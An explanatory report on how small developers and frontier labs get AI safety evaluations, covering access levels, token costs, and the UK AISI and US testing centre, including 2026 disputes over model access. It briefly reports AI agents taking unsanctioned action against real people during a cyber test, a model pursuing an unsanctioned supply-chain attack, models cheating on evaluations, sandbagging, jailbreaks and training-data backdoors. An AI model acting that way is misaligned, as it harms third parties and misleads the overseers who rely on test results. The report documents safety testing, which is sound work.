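# Access to AI safety evaluation services for small developers and frontier labs

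## What a shared evaluation service does and what a test costs

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might let a model act freely on a simulated company network, ask it to troubleshoot a laboratory method that could also be used to grow a pathogen, or try to persuade it to comply with a harmful request. AI developers run many such tests on their own models, but they have a reason to judge those models generously, so developers, governments and researchers also rely on outside bodies, platforms and tools. A shared evaluation service tests models from more than one developer, or lets many developers run the same tests.

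Governments run some of these services. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US Commerce Department has a testing centre that was formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Other services are non-profits, such as METR, or public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

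The users of shared evaluation services differ in size and in how they release their models. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Small developers are start-ups and small or medium-sized firms that train, adapt or build on models. Some developers of either size publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model. Others keep their models closed, and outsiders can use them only through the developer's service and on its terms.

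### Choosing a target and getting access

Before an institute can test whether a new model could help an amateur break into a company's computers, someone has to work out how that harm would happen and turn the answer into questions that a test can settle. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) counts this as part of developing an evaluation, and it takes people who understand both the danger and the models. The paper judges that there are few such people in biosecurity.

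The institute also has to choose which model to test, and new models arrive faster than testers can evaluate them. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, points out that each release needs a fresh evaluation and that a meaningful comparison often requires re-testing earlier models under the same conditions. Only testing that starts before the public release, known as pre-deployment testing, can still change the developer's decision to release.

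If the model is closed, the institute needs permission, which can allow different levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. With white-box access, the tester also sees the parameters and internal workings, and can retrain the model in whatever way the test requires. Grey-box access lies between them. It might include fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data, or log-probabilities, which show how likely each piece of output was under the model's calculations.

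Test results also depend on which version of the model the tester gets. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. To find out, testers ask the developer to provide a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that teaches a model to refuse, and to switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Both requests are compatible with black-box access, since the tester still sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

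The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels to fill that gap.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
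|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, with and without refusal training and filters; read its reasoning | System prompt, topics excluded from training, list of safeguards and filter performance, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | All of AL1; fine-tune it, change how it samples its output, see log-probabilities and filter responses | All of AL1; methods of internal tests, tool configurations, sampling settings | At least 20 business days |
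| AL3 | All of AL2; read and change internal states, fine-tune with a custom objective, inspect the filters directly | All of AL2; breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 where the release decision depends on the result. This matching is their own interpretation, and they concede that the code leaves room for disagreement. They worked from public documents, so some evaluators may already have more access than they assume. Even the lowest level is fairly demanding, because every level gives evaluators at least twenty business days, while evaluators of recent frontier models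 have often had a week or less.

Developers have reasons to limit outside access. Log-probabilities can let an outsider infer a model's size and architecture, and an attacker could use a stolen record of which tricks defeat the filters. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, which is scarce in the weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues propose measures that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, on-site document rooms and a dedicated liaison, and they consider AL2 feasible today. White-box testing of closed models is further off, and when they wrote the paper they knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted it.

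One kind of access does not readily replace another. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outputs alone, even with extensive documentation, and a tester with five days will not get through a hundred pages of internal results. Log-probabilities do help a little when time is short, though, because they reduce the random variation in results, so a tester needs fewer runs.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model for as long as they like, inspect it and retrain it, without asking permission or signing an agreement. The costs of testing remain, and some grow, because the tester has to find the processors and engineers to keep a large model running. The test should also go deeper, because the public can do more to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that if users can fine-tune a model for harmful ends, the people who develop the tests need to be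 able to do the same. Testing only the released version of an open-weight model reveals little about the version that someone will modify to stop it refusing requests. Thurnherr and colleagues add that weights can leak, so it may sometimes make sense to test a closed model as if its weights were public.

### Building the tasks

The institute in the example now needs tasks, perhaps a set of small computer networks with known weaknesses and a hidden file to retrieve from each. A reusable set works on any model, which is one reason to share it. Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities, is harder to share. It includes prompts, tools and the software that lets a model work in many steps, and testers often have to tune these to a particular model by trial and error. This tuning can require as much access to the model as the test itself.

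Who should build a test also depends on how much secret information it requires. Thurnherr and colleagues compare two tests for biological weapons. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon may require classified material and deep access to the model, so a government institute should build it in-house. A test of whether a model helps people carry out relevant tasks with public knowledge requires biologists but probably no clearance, so a government can pay outside groups to build several versions. Both approaches leave conflicts of interest. AI companies hold much of the expertise and gain from favourable tests, and outside evaluators who depend on contracts from those companies have a reason to please them.

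Published guidance gives newcomers only partial help. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes, does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It also leaves out red-teaming (attacks on a model's safeguards) and tests of agents, which are systems that use tools to act over many steps. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including METR.

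### Running them, and the bill

Tests of hacking ability need an isolated environment, and isolating it takes skill. In 2026 AISI disclosed that its agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI has since changed its security. The other large need is compute, the processor time the model uses. Outsiders usually pay for it by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long.

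A hypothetical test of 400 tasks, each attempted once, gives a rough idea of the cost. If the model produces 2 million output tokens per task at $20 per million, each task costs $40 and the whole run costs $16,000. If the model succeeds on half the tasks, the standard error of its score, the usual measure of chance variation, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 400, or 2.5 percentage points. With 100 tasks, the run would cost $4,000 and the standard error would be 5 points.

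Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, halving it costs four times as much. The number of tasks also limits what a tester can conclude. If two models score 50% and 57% on 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, assuming the results are independent, so the gap could easily be luck. With 400 tasks each, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the gap starts to be evidence of a real difference.

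These figures leave out staff, who may well cost more than the tokens, and input tokens, which add up with agents because the model re-reads its earlier work. The formula also treats tasks as independent and interchangeable, although some are far harder than others. In guidance for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty and separate the sources of variation.

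The 2 million tokens are the least certain number in the example. In July 2026 AISI warned that low compute budgets can make a model look weaker than it is. Most agent tests stop an attempt once it has used a set allowance of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised that allowance step by step and measured the scores. On AISI's suite of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. A longer exercise, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

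A limited token allowance understates what models can do. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI measures the effect with a time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the strongest models on its hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test that keeps the same cap will also understate how fast models improve.

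Extra compute does not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind the warning, compared the usual budgets with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
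| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The set-up was also generous, because models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and any correct one counted. In half of the runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The hacking results all come from runs with feedback. This is fairly realistic, since an attacker generally knows whether an attack has worked, but the hacking scores still describe a favourable case.

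McFadyen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score. The low-compute end of the curve also shows what a poorly funded attacker could do. METR (2026) similarly suggests that a raw score is enough where more spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending where more of it brings high returns.

This advice is hard to follow on a small budget. If each of the 400 tasks in the example used 50 million output tokens, the cost would rise from $16,000 to $400,000. AISI's budgets also count input tokens, which are usually cheaper, so a 50-million-token budget by its definition would cost less. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, or up to 17.75 billion tokens per model. AISI is working on ways to predict the results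 of expensive runs from cheap ones, but still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

AISI has released a tool that cuts waste in another part of the design. Evaluators often repeat every task a fixed number of times to average out chance, even when the answer is clear after a few runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes the tool, a free software package called optstop. After each batch of runs, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range in which the model's true success rate probably lies, for single tasks and for groups of tasks. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or when further runs have stopped narrowing it. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

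Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. A model that succeeds at an attack once in a hundred tries on average will show no successes in 100 tries about 37% of the time, and a tester who stopped there would call it harmless. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which makes it test for longer.

Pilditch, who wrote the optstop package, checked it in nine settings of about 200 items with ten repeats each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, and changed scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the settings were question-answering and writing benchmarks, and included none of the long agent tasks that cost the most. Savings were also smaller for pass/fail scores near 50%, at 59%. The $16,000 example has a score of this kind and no repeats to cut. Its 97%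 interval would still be about 11 points wide after all 400 tasks, compared with Pilditch's target of 5 points, so only the second stopping rule could end it early. Pilditch says that leaner designs leave less to save. Optstop also reduces the number of attempts, while AISI's July warning is about the length of each one. A tester can spend the savings on longer attempts, but only if the original plan included repeats.

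### Scoring, reporting and publishing

A program can score a hacking task by checking whether the agent retrieved the hidden file. A second language model usually grades medical advice or essays, and someone has to check its grading. Even a pass or fail score can mislead. An agent that refused halfway through, or whose tools broke, is recorded as a failure although it might have been capable of the task. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI staff went through 6,390 records of test runs to find such faults, and many of the records were dozens of pages long. Cheating can cause the opposite error, a pass for a model that may lack the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reading such records takes expert time, and AISI has built software to speed it up.

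In a pre-deployment test, the developer sees the results first and can still fix a safeguard or delay the release. Time is short again at this stage, since acting on a finding that arrives two days before launch conflicts with the launch schedule. The developer also has relevant information, such as whether its own tests found the same thing.

A full report on a biological or hacking test may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and Charnock and colleagues accept redaction and confidentiality agreements as ways to deal with that. But these measures can also hide an embarrassing result, and readers of the published version can't easily tell whether something was withheld for safety or to avoid embarrassment. An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model has a further reason to avoid embarrassing the developer.

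### Who controls a test

Most of the choices in this sequence can change the result. After a joint exercise with other institutes, AISI repeated an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". NIST says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations ["are only beginning to emerge"](NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

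 So it matters who makes the choices.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of control, a distinction they developed for a study of African evaluation projects. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers, what method it uses, and how to score and analyse the results. Its larger form, framework authority, is the power to set the rules, including what counts as harm and which measures to use, while its smaller form, content authority, is only the power to supply tasks, data or languages within rules that others have set.

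Infrastructure authority is control of the compute, data, funding and model access on which a test depends. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator has this authority only if it controls these resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. A charitable grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while free credits from an AI company count only in part. Different parties often hold the two kinds of authority. The institute in the example may have written all 400 of its tasks, but it still has no test if the lab closes its account on the third day.

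Four questions show how a service divides this control, whether it is a government institute or a public leaderboard.

1. Who gets in, and on what terms? A service may take any developer that applies, only those it invites, or only those that agree to take part. The terms include the depth of access, the time allowed and the price.
2. Who sets the agenda? This is design authority: the choice of risks, tasks and scoring rules, and the power to change them.
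3. Who supplies and rations the staff, the compute and the access to models? This is infrastructure authority, and it covers the power to withdraw those things as well as to grant them.
4. Who may publish the result? The answer may be the evaluator, the developer, both together or neither, and it includes who can cut or delay a report before the public sees it.

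## The UK AI Security Institute and the frontier labs

AISI runs two evaluation services. Its staff test a few labs' most capable models before release, under voluntary agreements. It also gives away evaluation software that anyone can download and run, chiefly a framework called Inspect and a library of ready-made tests called Inspect Evals. A frontier lab can use both services, but a start-up or a university group will normally have only the software. Academics can also compete for AISI's research grants.

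### Testing before release

In these tests AISI can work with a version of the model that is not available to ordinary customers. As a "trusted testing partner", it can switch off the developer's filters for dangerous behaviour.

The AI Security Institute lists research areas that include AI help with cyber-attacks, the strength of safeguards and the use of AI to influence people's views. It also lists autonomy, which covers whether a model could copy itself, carry out AI research or evade attempts to control it.

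This mainly gives a lab a list of weaknesses while there is still time to fix them. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. The labs also get a research partner. AISI and Anthropic studied how small amounts of corrupted training data can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and an agreement with Google DeepMind in late 2025 provided for shared data and joint papers.

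A government tester also has contacts that a private contractor would struggle to match. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes close work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence science agencies. These contacts matter most for weapons tests that may need classified material. They also mean that a lab's results inform AISI's dealings with national security partners and foreign governments, which the lab may not want.

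The company still decides whether to release the model. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it can't insist on testing them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could change this.

AISI publishes some of its results. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, combined results from two years of testing. AISI has also published findings that a lab might not welcome, even though it depends on the same labs for access to their next models. In October 2026, for example, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the victims rely on).

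### Money, staff and compute

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. Some of the figures below come from DSIT's annual report (2026), and most of the others come from AISI. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reported the newest sum, which comes from the October 2026 Budget.

| Resource | Figure | Date of the figure | Source |
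|---|---|---|---|
| Regular funding | £66 million per financial year | June 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| Additional funding | £120 million, with no period given | October 2026 | The Straits Times |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | July 2026 | DSIT |
| Compute | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | June 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| Models tested since 2023 | More than 30 | December 2025 | Beaumont |
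| Research grants | More than £15 million | June 2026 | AI Security Institute |

AISI's annual budget is large for a public testing body. Its US counterpart has about an eighth as much, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

AISI tested more than 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, or a little more than one a month. DSIT's July 2026 report repeats the figure of "more than 30", so it doesn't show how many AISI has tested since. The monthly average is only a rough guide, because the technical staff also do research and build software, and some models need far more work than others. But at that pace, AISI could not take on every start-up that wanted a test.

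Staff time is probably the tightest limit on AISI's testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the August 2026 report on its agents' unsanctioned actions. Several teams worked on security changes during the pause, which left fewer people for testing. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity.

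AISI has priority in the national AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme, but it can't spend the £1.5 billion they are worth. It can use the public processors to run open-weight models and its own experiments. It can't run a closed model on them unless the developer hands over the weights, so its computing power does not make it less dependent on the labs.

The extra £120 million equals almost two years of AISI's regular funding, but it may not pay for many more tests. The Treasury said the money would go towards developing standards that guard against the risks of AI, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*.

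### Who chooses the risks and the models

Ministers decide which harms AISI works on. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* set out the institute's remit at its founding in November 2023, which ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI altogether. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, narrowed the remit when he renamed the institute in February 2025.

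The announcement, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, focused the institute on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were no longer part of that focus. The announcement also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Even so, a university group studying whether models treat job applicants unfairly could no longer expect much help from AISI's testers.

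Ministers decide which harms are worth testing for, and AISI's scientists design the tests. In 2025 the scientists built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and tried out ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

In July 2026 the government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This shortened the political line of control over AISI. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the move, *Machinery of Government changes*, also announced an AI Taskforce to drive overall AI strategy. Ollie Ilott leads the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

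In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung both AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She had been AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

Being close to the Prime Minister probably helps when AISI needs something from a foreign government or a very large company. It also puts the testers beside a taskforce whose job includes finding growth and prosperity in AI. The same tension existed at DSIT, which had a similar double role.

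AISI's main published criterion for choosing which models to test dates from October 2024. In its first year, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general-purpose capabilities. Nobody knows a model's capabilities before testing it, so AISI suggested using training compute as a proxy. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, so a model trained with more compute than any earlier one is an obvious candidate for testing.

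AISI was describing its practice, and it did not set a numerical threshold or promise to test every model that qualified. The criterion is a sensible way to ration scarce staff if the aim is to learn what the strongest systems can do, but it works less well for finding every dangerous model. A small biology company might use modest compute to adapt an existing model into one that is very good at designing proteins but poor at most other tasks. The criterion would probably exclude that model, whatever its risk.

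A small developer does not appear to have any way to apply for a test. AISI's published material describes agreements with major developers but no application procedure, price list or queue. Cohere, a Canadian developer much smaller than OpenAI, comes closest to being an exception. According to Beaumont, it has a memorandum with the UK government that includes a commitment to work with AISI, as do Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an arrangement depends on the government's interest in the company, which a ten-person start-up would have trouble attracting.

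### What anyone can run

The start-up can instead install Inspect, an evaluation framework that AISI released as open-source software in May 2024. Such a framework handles the steps common to nearly every test. It passes tasks to a model, lets the model use tools, records what happened and scores the outcome. Inspect Evals followed later in 2024.

Before Inspect Evals, organisations tended to write their own versions of the same benchmarks. Allaire says in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that this duplicated work and left the code without peer review. It could also make results hard to compare. Inspect Evals is a library of shared versions that AISI built with the non-profits Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It launched with dozens of tests in fields including coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and safeguards.

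Inspect Evals saves the most time on tests of agents, which used to take a long time to set up. Cybench, for instance, is a set of hacking challenges for agents, each of which needs a working computer environment with a target to break into. Users can now install a software package and start such a benchmark on whichever model they choose with one command.

The software saves a start-up weeks of engineering, but not the running costs. The 400-task example in the previous section would still cost $16,000 in tokens if the start-up built its product on another company's model and paid by the token. Someone also has to check the transcripts. The result isn't independent either, because the start-up chooses the tests, runs them on its own model and can withhold a bad score. A customer therefore has less reason to trust the score than one from AISI.

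The tests in Inspect Evals are also public, so a model's training data may have included the answers. A frontier lab faces the same problem when it runs them, but it may also get an outside check from AISI's staff. For the lab, the software is mostly a convenience and a common standard. By the time Inspect Evals appeared, Inspect had more than 50 contributors, including frontier labs.

University groups perhaps gain the most relative to their resources. They can read the code, reproduce published results and add tests, including tests of bias or other harms outside AISI's remit. More than a dozen users had already added evaluations when AISI announced the library. Several other national institutes, as well as independent evaluators, have since adopted Inspect, so students who learn it can use the skill elsewhere.

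AISI has added further free tools. InspectCyber and ControlArena were in use by the end of 2025, and in October 2026 AISI announced Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. Unlike access to pre-release testing, access to these tools doesn't depend on anyone's continuing goodwill, because someone who has downloaded open-source software can keep using it even if AISI changes its priorities. However, a tool that nobody maintains will gradually stop working with new models.

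AISI's grants address a different shortage by paying outside researchers to work on reducing risks. The programmes are worth more than £15 million, and one of them, the Alignment Project, funds research on unintended autonomous behaviour. Beaumont reports thousands of proposals across AISI's programmes in 2025, so most applicants have probably been rejected. A successful group can hire people and buy compute, but the grant does not oblige any lab to give it access to an unreleased model.

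### The 2026 dispute over access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners. The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI, although it had given access to similar organisations in the US, and that UK officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had not answered ITPro's request for comment by publication.

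The government's first response avoided the point. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the House of Commons, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

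AISI later confirmed the central fact in a letter published that month and quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. It wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". By this account, Anthropic had excluded all organisations outside the US and had not singled out AISI. The letter does not give a reason. The US had temporarily stopped foreign users from accessing two earlier Anthropic models in June, which may have made the company cautious, but neither Anthropic nor the British government has confirmed a connection.

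The account of the second episode relies much more on anonymous sources. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, as Kelly (2026) relays in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official, whom *Politico* did not name, said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company replied to Kelly before publication.

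The official's claim is hard to reconcile with events earlier that month, unless AISI got access to GPT-6 Astra after a US review. That is possible, since a model can go through a US test and then a British one before its public release. In practice, the US review would then delay AISI's access, but AISI often has only a few days with a model, and a delay can take up all of that time.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment to Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* reports, so the figure reflects when the news was reported, and the restriction itself may have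 been longer or shorter.

The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the UK government had spent several weeks talking to the US government and the labs "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access and that Narayan did not name all the models being tested.

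Officials have confirmed that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 at its launch, that talks about access took place, and that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October. They have not confirmed the White House request or its reversal, which the press reported. The Argon test neither confirms nor refutes those reports, because Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

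The minister did not treat the outcome as secure, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI could lose access to the companies' models even if it had more money and staff than any other institute. It would need a law to compel companies to provide access, and a British law might do little good if the US government told the same companies to refuse.

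### The argument for a wider role

Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded in November 2026 that AISI should rely less on privileged access. They also want AISI to anchor the UK's market for AI assurance (checking AI systems and vouching for the results), which would bring it closer to small firms. The government's 2025 roadmap for this market estimated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, and the government has set up an £11 million fund for new assurance technology.

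Under the proposal, AISI would keep developing Inspect until it became the industry's standard tool, so that new testing firms would not have to build their own. AISI would also help write the requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, where the government may want a domestic supplier. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testing bodies in other fields, could then certify the firms that met those requirements. Government departments could choose suppliers from the list of certified firms, and the certificate would help those firms win private customers.

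This would take AISI beyond its remit as a security research body, and the two authors accept that ministers would have to decide to widen it. They also raise the main objection, which is that new duties could spread AISI's technical staff, its most valuable asset, too thin. AISI pays less than the private sector, so extra funding won't automatically bring in more people. They answer that less emphasis on pre-release testing would free up capacity, and that AISI should stay out of work that others can do. They give research funding as an example, which is a little awkward because AISI already runs grants.

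The proposal would save staff time in one respect. Once a team has written a good set of requirements, the accreditation service can check individual firms, whereas every new frontier model needs more work from AISI. But the people who could write the requirements are largely the same people who test the models, and they would have to revise the requirements as the models changed.

The hope of freeing up capacity also looks optimistic, because the government is adding to AISI's frontier work. On 30 November Burnham offered AI companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models and opened its capabilities to other countries. AISI will also publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

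Small developers would gain only indirectly from a larger assurance market. They could hire a certified firm, which might charge less because it had not had to build its own tools, but AISI still would not test their models. Burnham made his offer to "the AI companies", but the only developers he mentioned speaking to, or planning to speak to, were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the announcement included no instructions for how a start-up could take up the offer.

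## The US federal testing centre

CAISI does much the same work as AISI, for many of the same labs, with far less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements, and no law requires labs to submit models or act on the findings. In 2026 the White House tightened its control over the centre, and the public saw fewer of its results.

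### What the labs hand over

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, these agreements covered access to new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives a fairly full description of the terms.

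Labs frequently provide the centre with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of government can join the tests and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. The announcement sets no minimum period of access and does not mention the models' parameters or internal workings, so the agreements are hard to place on Charnock and colleagues' three-level scale.

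NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) says on its web page that it focuses on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. AISI's list is longer and includes autonomy and influence over people's views. CAISSI also says that it is responsible for leading unclassified evaluations, so another agency would presumably lead a classified one.

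In return, a lab learns about weaknesses that it can choose to fix. It also gets a single point of contact in the US government for testing, a role that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the centre. The benefit is hard to see from outside. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The centre may have found less, or the labs may have kept its findings private for security reasons.

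By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of models that the labs had not released. The figure isn't directly comparable with AISI's "more than 30" models, because one model can go through several evaluations and the US count appears to include tests after release.

The May announcement soon disappeared from NIST's website. White House officials told the centre to remove it while they completed an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times. The announcement was missing from NIST's list of the centre's news in early June and from a wider list of AI news in mid-November.

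The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are probably still in force, as taking down the announcement would not in itself have cancelled them. In July two sources told Transformer that the centre was still testing frontier models, and in late November its web page still listed voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks. However, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that these three agreements are still in force since the announcement was taken down.

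### From the Commerce Department to the White House

Lutnick reshaped the centre in June 2025 and dropped "safety" from its name. It later renegotiated its existing partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect his directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, which included the spread of AI through the US economy, listed first, support for American AI abroad and competition with China. The US centre is responsible for both testing AI and promoting growth, while Britain assigns the promotion of growth to a taskforce that sits alongside its testers.

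In April 2026, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had led the centre for four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

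President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST's director, and the order does not name CAISI.

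The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Developers can use it to ask the government whether a model is covered and, if it is, to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government can help choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The order puts the security agencies in charge of designing the government's most sensitive cyber test. It sets no minimum size for developers, so a start-up could in principle ask for a ruling on its model. However, the ruling concerns only advanced hacking ability, and developers can't practise a classified test beforehand. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A small company with an ordinary product would learn little more than that its model was not covered.

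Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI lobbied for the centre to keep its powers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that excessive testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) still described the centre as part of the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release.

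### The halt to published assessments

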